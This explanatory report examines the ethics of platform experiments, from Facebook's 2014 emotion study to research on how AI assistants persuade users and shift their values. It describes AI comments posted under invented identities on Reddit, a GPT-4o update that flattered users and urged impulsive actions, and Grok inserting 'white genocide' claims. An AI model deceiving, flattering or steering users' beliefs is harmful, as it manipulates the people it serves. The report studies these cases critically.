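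University researchers ran two of the comparison experiments with their boards' approval. One sent students fake emails to trick them into revealing passwords, and the other redirected spam to study who bought from it. Among the people who saw the original Facebook version, 26% thought the password experiment should not proceed and 28% thought the same of the spam experiment, slightly more than the 24% for Facebook's. A university board's approval doesn't guarantee that the public will approve.

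### Whether people object to experiments themselves

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues looked for Meyer's A/B illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about someone who either introduced policy A for everyone, introduced policy B for everyone, or ran a randomised experiment to compare them, and then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

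In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Printing it on their badges scored 3.93 and putting it on posters scored 4.35, but randomly assigning patients to one or the other scored only 2.74. The same pattern appeared in most of the other settings, including genetic testing, retirement plans and self-driving cars, and among both health professionals and the general public. Experiments with a basic income showed no clear effect. The ratings barely changed when people were told that the director would use the results to give everyone the better option, which fits Schechter and Bravo-Lillo's finding about purpose.

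In four of the experiments, 18% of those who read about a test complained in their written comments that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% made that complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, though the policy gave people no more choice than the test did.

Rob Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition* (2019). Across six studies, participants judged either changes in company policy or experiments that tested those changes. When participants found every policy in an experiment acceptable, they accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they objected to the experiment, but less than to the policy. In an interview for Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments*, Simonsohn gives the example of a company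 that wants its staff to exercise. He says people accept a test of paying staff to go to the gym but reject a test of fining them for not going, because they dislike the fine.

In *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), the same three researchers, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, also found a problem with Meyer's comparison. They imagine a choice between two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but a random choice between them is unacceptable to 60%. The random choice, which represents the experiment, scores worse than either dessert even though nobody in the example objects to experimentation itself. A fair comparison would therefore set the experiment against the policy each person likes least.

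Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how the same person would rate both policies. They asked 99 new people to rate both in seven of the nine scenarios, measured the correlation between the two ratings, and used it to pair ratings from the original data. The experiments averaged 3.48 and the lower-rated policy in each pair averaged 3.44, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. It remained in the two medical scenarios, which Dietvorst and colleagues considered flawed for other reasons. For example, the hospital director seemed to withhold a safety measure from some patients only in the experiment.

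Meyer's group responded with a better design in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), in which 1,955 people each rated two policies and an experiment comparing them in one of five scenarios. In four scenarios, the experiment still scored lower on average than each person's least-preferred policy. For genetic testing, the experiment averaged 3.17 and the least-preferred policy 3.65. The exception was self-driving cars, where the experiment averaged 3.62 and the policy 3.31. Across all five scenarios, 24% of participants called the experiment inappropriate without objecting to either policy. Opinion was divided, though, with 44% ranking the experiment as the worst option and 37% ranking it as the best.

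So some people do object to experiments as such, but not in every setting. Nina Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the effect when they closely repeated an original study, but they did not find it in six altered versions and concluded that it was not robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the altered versions changed too many things at once to show why the effect vanished.

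None of the scenarios from Meyer's group involved a social media feed, so they explain the anger at Facebook only by analogy. Simonsohn thinks people would have been even angrier if Facebook had shown sad posts to everyone without an experiment. They might have been, if Facebook had announced the change. But Facebook's ordinary ranking had always favoured some posts from friends over others, and few people protested, probably because few knew what it favoured.

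The inconsistency over consent also doesn't show which reaction is mistaken. Someone who demands consent for a test but not for the same change imposed on everyone could become consistent by dropping the demand or by extending it to the change. Meyer recommends dropping it for harmless comparisons, while Grimmelmann's view of Facebook's normal conduct points towards extending it. The two cases may also deserve different treatment, because a company that changes its product at least claims to offer users something better, while an experiment deliberately gives some of them a version that may be worse in order to learn from the result. That reason is weaker when, as in the emotion experiment, nobody knows in advance which version is worse.

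### What changed after 2014

In October 2014, Facebook announced closer review for research on sensitive subjects such as emotions and for work with outside academics. *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year* describes a large panel of privacy and data-security experts for research that goes beyond routine product testing. Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, both Facebook employees, described the process more fully in a 2016 law review article, *Evolving the IRB*. Staff received training, and a manager who knew the research area looked at each proposal and could pass it to a broader group from across the company. Reviewers considered the likely benefits, the possible harm, data protection and whether the study fitted what users would expect.

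Facebook's internal review system was an improvement on 2012, when the company had nothing comparable. But university review boards must include at least one member from outside the institution, while Facebook's reviewers worked for the company whose research they were judging. The test of users' expectations also let employees decide what users would accept.

Facebook could check such guesses cheaply. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo paid most respondents about a dollar each, so asking 200 people about a planned experiment would cost a few hundred dollars. After an earlier survey of this kind, their own team concluded that the benefits of an already approved study no longer seemed to outweigh its risks. The method also seems reasonably accurate. In the 2014 survey, 7% of respondents disapproved of an experiment on security warnings that the team had run. Among the experiment's participants, between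 3% and 8% had thought it should not go ahead, depending on how one counts those who declined to answer.

The law has changed less. In 2026, the Common Rule still mainly covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so it does not cover tests that a company pays for itself. A Maryland law extends the federal protections to all research on people in the state. In September 2014, Grimmelmann and Henry asked the state's attorney general to act, but no case against Facebook followed. Warner and Senator Deb Fischer proposed the DETOUR Act in 2019, which would have required large platforms to get informed consent for behavioural experiments and set up independent review boards, but Congress has not passed it.

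European law offers more protection, though it does not generally require companies to get consent before an A/B test. Companies need a legal basis to process personal data, but consent is only one of several. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems pose to elections and to people's well-being. It also requires them to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The AI Act comes closer to a consent rule, because it requires informed consent for some real-world tests of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems intended to influence how people vote. But the Act takes effect in stages, and its high-risk list does not cover the ordinary ranking of posts.

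University boards have sometimes continued to reason as Cornell's did. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes an experiment that used Meta's A/B testing service to compare advertisements for Covid-19 vaccination in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin's board allowed the researchers not to seek consent, because Meta handled all contact with users and passed on only totals. The risk was low, and people could at least see that they were looking at an advertisement. But who holds the data has little to do with whether someone is trying to change a person's behaviour. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests that researchers testing anything sensitive or deceptive should use a website they control, so that they can ask for consent or explain the study afterwards.

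Later feed experiments show that asking for consent need not ruin the results. The participants in Meta's 2020 election studies agreed to take part, and so did the X users whose feeds Piccardi and colleagues reordered. They knew that researchers might change their feeds but not how, and most of the X users noticed no difference. Requiring consent does reduce the number of participants, and those who agree tend to differ from other users. The X experiment was far too small to detect an effect as small as the one in Facebook's emotion study. Always requiring consent would therefore make very small effects hard to study, including those that might matter across a whole population.

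### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran an experiment on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling them or the company. The forum has nearly four million members, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Over about four months, the team's accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some accounts used false identities, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the team first used a second AI system to guess the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person they were replying to from that person's earlier posts.

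The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. They had a rule against undisclosed AI comments and said they would have refused permission if asked. The researchers replied that asking first would have made the study unrealistic, that a person had checked every comment before it was posted, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Their draft reported that the AI comments changed people's stated views three to six times as often as human comments did.

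A university ethics committee had looked at this plan beforehand. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review. Reddit threatened legal action, and the team agreed not to publish.

The Zurich experiment is harder to defend than Facebook's. Facebook withheld genuine posts that remained available elsewhere, while the Zurich team told people invented stories about traumatic experiences. Meyer's argument doesn't cover this, because it applies to versions that would be acceptable as a policy for everyone, and a forum full of fake survivors would not be. Members had come to the forum hoping that someone might change their minds, so they welcomed persuasion, but they objected to being deceived about who was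 doing it. Openness about the source can evidently matter even to people who have asked to be influenced.

### Whether companies now test less or publish less

Meyer and her fellow ethicists warned in 2014 that the outcry would drive such research underground. Testing does not seem to have declined. In a 2017 Harvard Business Review article, Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke wrote that Facebook, Google, Amazon and several other companies each ran more than 10,000 online experiments a year. Most tested ordinary features such as layouts, so these counts don't show whether companies became more cautious about experiments on emotions or politics.

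The evidence that platforms publish less is mostly anecdotal. Simonsohn says in the Esade interview that several companies stopped working with academics on experiments after the backlash, but he gives no names or numbers. Facebook withdrew the video about its hard-news test when Sifry asked about it in 2014. But in 2017 it worked with academics to publish the results of its 2012 voting experiment, and for the 2020 election studies it gave up control over the conclusions.

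In November 2025, Reuters reported a more troubling example from court filings by US school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. According to the filings, Meta began a study with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020, called Project Mercury, of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison of themselves with others. The districts allege that Meta then ended the project without publishing the findings and dismissed them internally as a product of negative media coverage. One employee reportedly insisted that the effect on social comparison was causal, and another reportedly compared keeping quiet about the findings to the conduct of tobacco companies.

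Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because participants' expectations may have influenced their answers. But the Danish experiment on giving up Facebook had the same weakness and was still published, and Meta could have released its results with a warning. The filings come from one side of a lawsuit, and that side's lawyers chose which messages to quote.

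Nothing in the filings ties the decision to the 2014 outcry, and a company has obvious reasons to hide evidence that its product makes people unhappy. Consent would not have solved this problem, because people who give up Facebook for a study already know they are taking part. A duty to ask users protects them from secret tests but does not entitle them, or anyone else, to the results. No platform has released figures for how many experiments on mood, voting and opinion it ran before and after 2014 and how many of those it published, so it is unclear whether the outcry reduced publication.

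## Whether the results carry over to AI assistants and to people's values

A single conversation with an AI model can move people's opinions on a political issue by several points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually does, though most of the change fades within months. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told the model to argue for one side. Nobody seems to have tracked people's values over months of ordinary use of an assistant. The Facebook and search experiments are only a partial guide to what such a study would find, because each depended on something that an assistant lacks or does differently.

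### No friends to show, and one answer instead of a list

Facebook's voting notice raised turnout when it showed friends' faces and had no detectable effect without them. An assistant can remind people to vote, but it can't show them their friends' faces, so its reminders will probably have less effect. Most of the extra votes that Bond and colleagues estimated came through friends, who could see one another's reports of voting. Conversations with an assistant are private, so their effects don't spread this way unless users tell someone about them.

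An assistant can still get people to act without involving their friends, at least when the act is small and immediate. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted for about ten minutes with an AI or a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the team gave the same people another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated. Getting someone to go to a polling station weeks after a chat would be much harder.

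Tact and envy, two possible explanations for the results of the Facebook emotion experiment, also depend on friends, so they should matter little with an assistant. But users could still imitate its language. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had people discuss a dilemma with a chatbot and then write advice about it. The advice shared more words with the chatbot's messages to that person than with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. The difference was 5 to 7 percentage points of the distinct content words in the advice.

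The comparison with search rankings suggests that assistants could have a stronger influence. A ranking seems to work mainly by affecting which pages people read, but a searcher can always scroll down. An assistant that gives one answer removes that option. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, published by Epstein and colleagues in 2022, tested this in three experiments with 1,736 Americans choosing between Australian candidates. In one, participants questioned a simulation of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. A single biased answer produced a vote manipulation power (VMP) of more than 40%, and several answers with the same bias produced more than 65%. If support was evenly split at first, about 20 and 33 people in every 100 switched, respectively. One short answer therefore shifted votes about as much as several minutes with a biased ranking, though again with unfamiliar candidates and an immediate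 second vote.

An assistant's answer also depends on the question. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found across 21 studies that people tend to choose search terms that fit what they already believe. They then showed 774 people ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite prompts, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The answers acknowledged the other side, but people's beliefs still differed afterwards depending on which answer they had read.

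| Topic | Gap after Google results (d) | Gap after a ChatGPT answer (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

The Google figures come from separate groups of participants, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support a general rule that a single answer influences people more than a list of links. A single answer can include both sides of an issue, including one that may be missing from a page of links found with a slanted query.

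If people mostly ask questions that suit their beliefs, an assistant will push them in different directions rather than all in the same one. But the company behind it can change how it answers everyone. In another of Leung and Urminsky's studies, 793 people asked a chatbot their own questions about age and mental ability. The researchers instructed one version to give the most relevant answer and another to give a balanced one. People who received balanced answers ended up with a more positive view of how mental abilities change with age (an average of 3.98 against 3.40), and they found the answers just as useful and relevant as the other group did.

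### Conversations that argue back

An AI assistant can reply when a reader disagrees, unlike a Facebook notice or a search result, and this should make it more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Others read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Compared with a control group, the message moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for one model and 52% more persuasive for another.

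Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in two smaller US studies, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Neither interaction nor tailoring the message to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

The amount of information may explain some of the disagreement. A nine-minute conversation contains far more text than a 200-word message, so the British comparison does not isolate the effect of answering objections. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its effect fell by 4.2 points and was no larger than that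 of debaters who had practised against it. The slower version could still answer objections, but it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points in the 2025 experiments. An assistant could therefore make the same case to everyone and be almost as persuasive, so a company would not need detailed profiles of its users to influence them.

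Elections are a harder test because people already know the candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in the Nature commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe such experiments, which Lin and colleagues ran before recent elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support for the candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved nearly four points towards Harris, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), while opponents of the promoted candidates in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, puts many of the shifts among opposition voters at ten points or more. The effect was also at least ten points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Like search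 rankings, these conversations seem to have less effect where people's views are more settled.

| What the AI argued for | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harris or Trump, 2024 | 2–3 points | about a third left after one month |
| UK policies, 2025 study | about 10 points | 36–42% left after one month |
| UK policies, 2026 study | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| A donation from a £1 bonus | 21.3 pence | none detected after about 4.5 months |

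The first three rows show how far people moved on an opinion scale. A ten-point change does not mean that ten more people in every 100 would vote differently, because many of those who moved would have stayed on the same side.

The rows on British policies suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of it survived each month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but about 14% remained in the 2026 follow-up after five to ten months. Although the two studies used different models and issues, part of the change seems to last, and that part could build up. If every conversation left another 1.9 points, ten on the same subject would leave 19. But the confidence interval for the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and they leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work.

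Conversations seem better at weakening existing loyalties than at strengthening them. Lin's chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on existing supporters. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, reports a similar pattern for GPT-4. Facebook's voting notice instead brought out people who may already have known whom they preferred. The new experiments therefore give more support to Epstein's claim that undecided or opposed voters can be swayed than to Zittrain's worry about mobilising one side.

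These experiments also took place under favourable conditions. Researchers paid people to spend several minutes on a political argument with no rival campaign, and participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The Zurich experiment on Reddit used a real forum, but its results exist only in an unpublished draft.

### What daily use might add

Someone who uses an assistant every day could come to trust it, and small influences could then accumulate. That person could equally get used to its habits and start to discount them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* offers some evidence for accumulation. Participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed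 with them. After 300 trials, their own judgements had become more biased. But people may give up a guess about ambiguous faces far more easily than a moral conviction.

Political conversations with assistants also seem fairly rare. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, most of them with ChatGPT or other commercial models. Political content appeared in 3.9%, and users mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document. OpenAI reported about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 per user. If a typical conversation has five messages, the average user has about five conversations a week and a political one about every five weeks. The real figure could be quite different, because Zu's collections do not represent all users and a few heavy users raise the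 average.

At that rate, an effect that loses 60% of its strength each month would hardly build up. Even with a new conversation of equal strength every month, the total would level off at:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 times the effect of one conversation

Only the slower-fading part could grow much beyond this. However, the calculation covers only openly political conversations, and values may come up more often when people ask for advice about work, family or money, which Zu did not count as political.

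An assistant would probably lose some of its influence if people knew it was slanted. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's economic misconceptions when they had reason to think it politically biased. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning before a conversation also helped people resist persuasion, though both effects depend on people being aware of the possible influence.

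### Influence without an attempt to persuade

Most people open an AI assistant to get help with a task, not to find a political argument, so any influence on their views comes along with that help. In the best-known early experiment on this, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested text favouring one side. These participants' posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side.

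The researchers had chosen that slant, but users saw it as help with their own writing. Rahman and colleagues summarise a later study of biased writing assistants in which most participants did not realise that they had been influenced. Warnings did not reduce the effect, which is less reassuring than the result on warnings before political conversations. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence has presented the argument as their own, which may make it harder for them to dismiss.

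Other experiments varied the slant of a chatbot that people used to make a decision. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people how they would change US defence spending. People whose chatbot framed the subject around particular values chose different budgets from people whose chatbot was neutral. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes a University of Washington study in which biased versions of ChatGPT influenced 299 Republicans and Democrats. One test used obscure issues, such as covenant marriage, on which few people would have had firm opinions.

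A slant can also arise without anyone choosing it. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions, although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the information was accurate and the question neutral. A summary has to leave most things out, so it can favour one view without containing an error.

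Yujin Potter and colleagues found a similar effect on voting intentions in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024). Before Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 race, they had 935 registered US voters discuss Biden and Trump with one of three models, none of which was instructed to support Biden. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. However, participants were paid to discuss the candidates, and the result shows only the immediate effect. No comparable study has measured how ordinary use over weeks or months affects political views.

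### Two updates that reached every user

A company can change an assistant for its whole user base in a day. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a post titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

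OpenAI had run an A/B test before the release, and users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the good results. User approval is a poor safeguard against flattery, because people tend to enjoy being agreed with.

Everyone received the same update, but it would not have pushed everyone's opinions in the same direction. A flattering assistant encourages both supporters and opponents of higher taxes in their views, so both could become more certain while average opinion stayed the same.

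The second case came closer to influencing all users in the same way. On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions and monitor the chatbot around the clock. A single edit put the same subject in front of very different users, though some of Grok's replies treated the claim as disputed.

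Neither company measured any effect on users' views, so these cases show how far a change can reach but not how it affects people. OpenAI could have measured this, because its A/B test created two comparable groups before the release, and a few survey questions could have shown whether the groups had begun to think differently from each other. In its account, the company mentions only how users responded to the model.

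Users noticed both changes within days because the behaviour was so strange. A small change in emphasis would be harder to notice. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The answers drifted gradually and sometimes shifted abruptly. Some shifts coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation. Many were mild but affected a wide range of questions. All the models also changed their answers to some degree when the question included a detail such as "I am a Democrat", so the same model might influence two users differently. The study did not measure any effect on voters.

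### From opinions to values

People can change their minds about a policy without changing their values, and most of the persuasion in the British experiments seems to have worked through beliefs about facts. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of several strategies, and supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, was less effective than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

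Two studies from 2026 are closer to testing effects on values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement, and had non-moral conversations about four others. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above five, and for strictness if they had rated it below five.

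| Direction of the chatbot's argument | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| No moral argument (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts lasted for two weeks, longer than one might expect from a short chat. But regression to the mean could also produce such shifts. A very low rating is partly due to chance, so the same person will tend to give a higher one next time, and a very high rating will tend to be followed by a lower one. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they already tended to move. The neutral scenarios started near the middle of the scale, where these movements mostly cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. Choosing the direction of the argument at random would have been a simpler safeguard.

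Even if the whole effect is real, it concerns judgements about particular cases. Participants rated the same scenarios each time, so the study cannot show whether they would judge a new case differently. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders changed much less consistently than their ratings. If they had come to care less about fairness in general, both should have changed.

Rahman and colleagues did use an established measure of values, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's questionnaire. It describes 57 people with different priorities, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person resembles them. The researchers divided it into three equivalent parts and gave 200 American adults one part after each of three tasks. In each task, participants read a real dilemma, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay, and wrote advice.

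In the second task, 150 of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models were instructed to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The main outcome was how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

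After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal values than the control group did. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale and came mostly from values to do with success and status. Divided by the spread of scores before anyone used the AI, the shift was 0.37 to 0.51 (Glass's d). All three models moved people in nearly the same direction, although they came from different companies and nobody had instructed them to do so. By the next task, which took about six minutes without AI, the difference from the control group was close to zero.

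About a third of the narrowing between those two measurements came from the control group, which had also moved slightly towards personal values, and the rest came from the chatbot groups moving back. People may have been thinking about ambition because they had discussed somebody's career or independence. The study had no group that discussed the dilemma with another person, so it cannot show whether the AI was responsible or whether any conversation would have had the same effect. The chats also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary.

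Rahman and colleagues describe the result as a temporary change in which values are active during a decision. It is not evidence that people became more ambitious, and those who had used the chatbots did not become more alike in how they ranked their values. A temporary change could still matter if someone makes an important choice while talking to an assistant, because a job accepted during a ten-minute conversation may last for years.

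Lasting changes in people's values are possible in principle. A review of 25 experiments designed to change values found small to medium effects on the values people reported, and one 30-minute exercise still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Those experiments targeted values openly, for example by asking people to reflect on why a named value mattered. An assistant told to do this every day might well change people's values lastingly, but in the evidence so far on neutral conversations, the shift disappeared within minutes.

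### An experiment that could settle the question

A real test would randomly assign people to assistants with different leanings and have them use these as usual for at least six months. When giving advice, one version could slightly emphasize achievement and independence, and another tradition and duties to others. A third group would keep the ordinary version. None of the assistants should try to persuade anyone, because the aim is to measure the effect of a steady emphasis in everyday help.

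Existing studies have already done parts of this. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But each conversation lasted at most 500 seconds, and on any given issue all four models argued for the same side. In a 2025 study by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 981 people used assigned versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. This shows that a trial lasting weeks is practical, but the study measured outcomes such as loneliness and dependence on the chatbot, not values.

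The number of participants would depend on the smallest effect worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups, after adjusting for people's earlier answers, each group needs roughly:

n ≈ 16 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here r is the correlation between people's earlier and later scores. If d is 0.05 and r is 0.7, each group needs about 3,300 people, plus extra to allow for dropouts. Without adjusting for earlier scores, each group would need about 6,400.

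Participants should complete the full Schwartz questionnaire before the trial, several times during it, at the end and again six months later. They should not complete it soon after using the assistant, or their answers may reflect the kind of brief shift that Rahman and colleagues found. The researchers should also ask about moral cases that participants never discussed with the assistant, and record some behaviour, such as donations or volunteering. It would be good evidence of value shaping if the two leaning groups came to rank their values differently and judge unfamiliar cases differently, and if these differences lasted after they went back to ordinary assistants. Differences only in their opinions on subjects they had discussed would not be good evidence of value shaping.

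Participants could agree to use an assistant that might emphasize different things than usual, and learn only at the end how it differed. The Meta and X feed trials worked in much the same way. Assigning whole workplaces or universities to one version would also measure what people pass on to each other, but it would require many more participants.

The trial would be most informative with people who do not yet use an assistant regularly, because a test on long-standing users could miss an influence that had already happened. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on changed opinions, but switching it off did not. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, according to an estimate cited by Teng and colleagues, so new users are getting harder to recruit.
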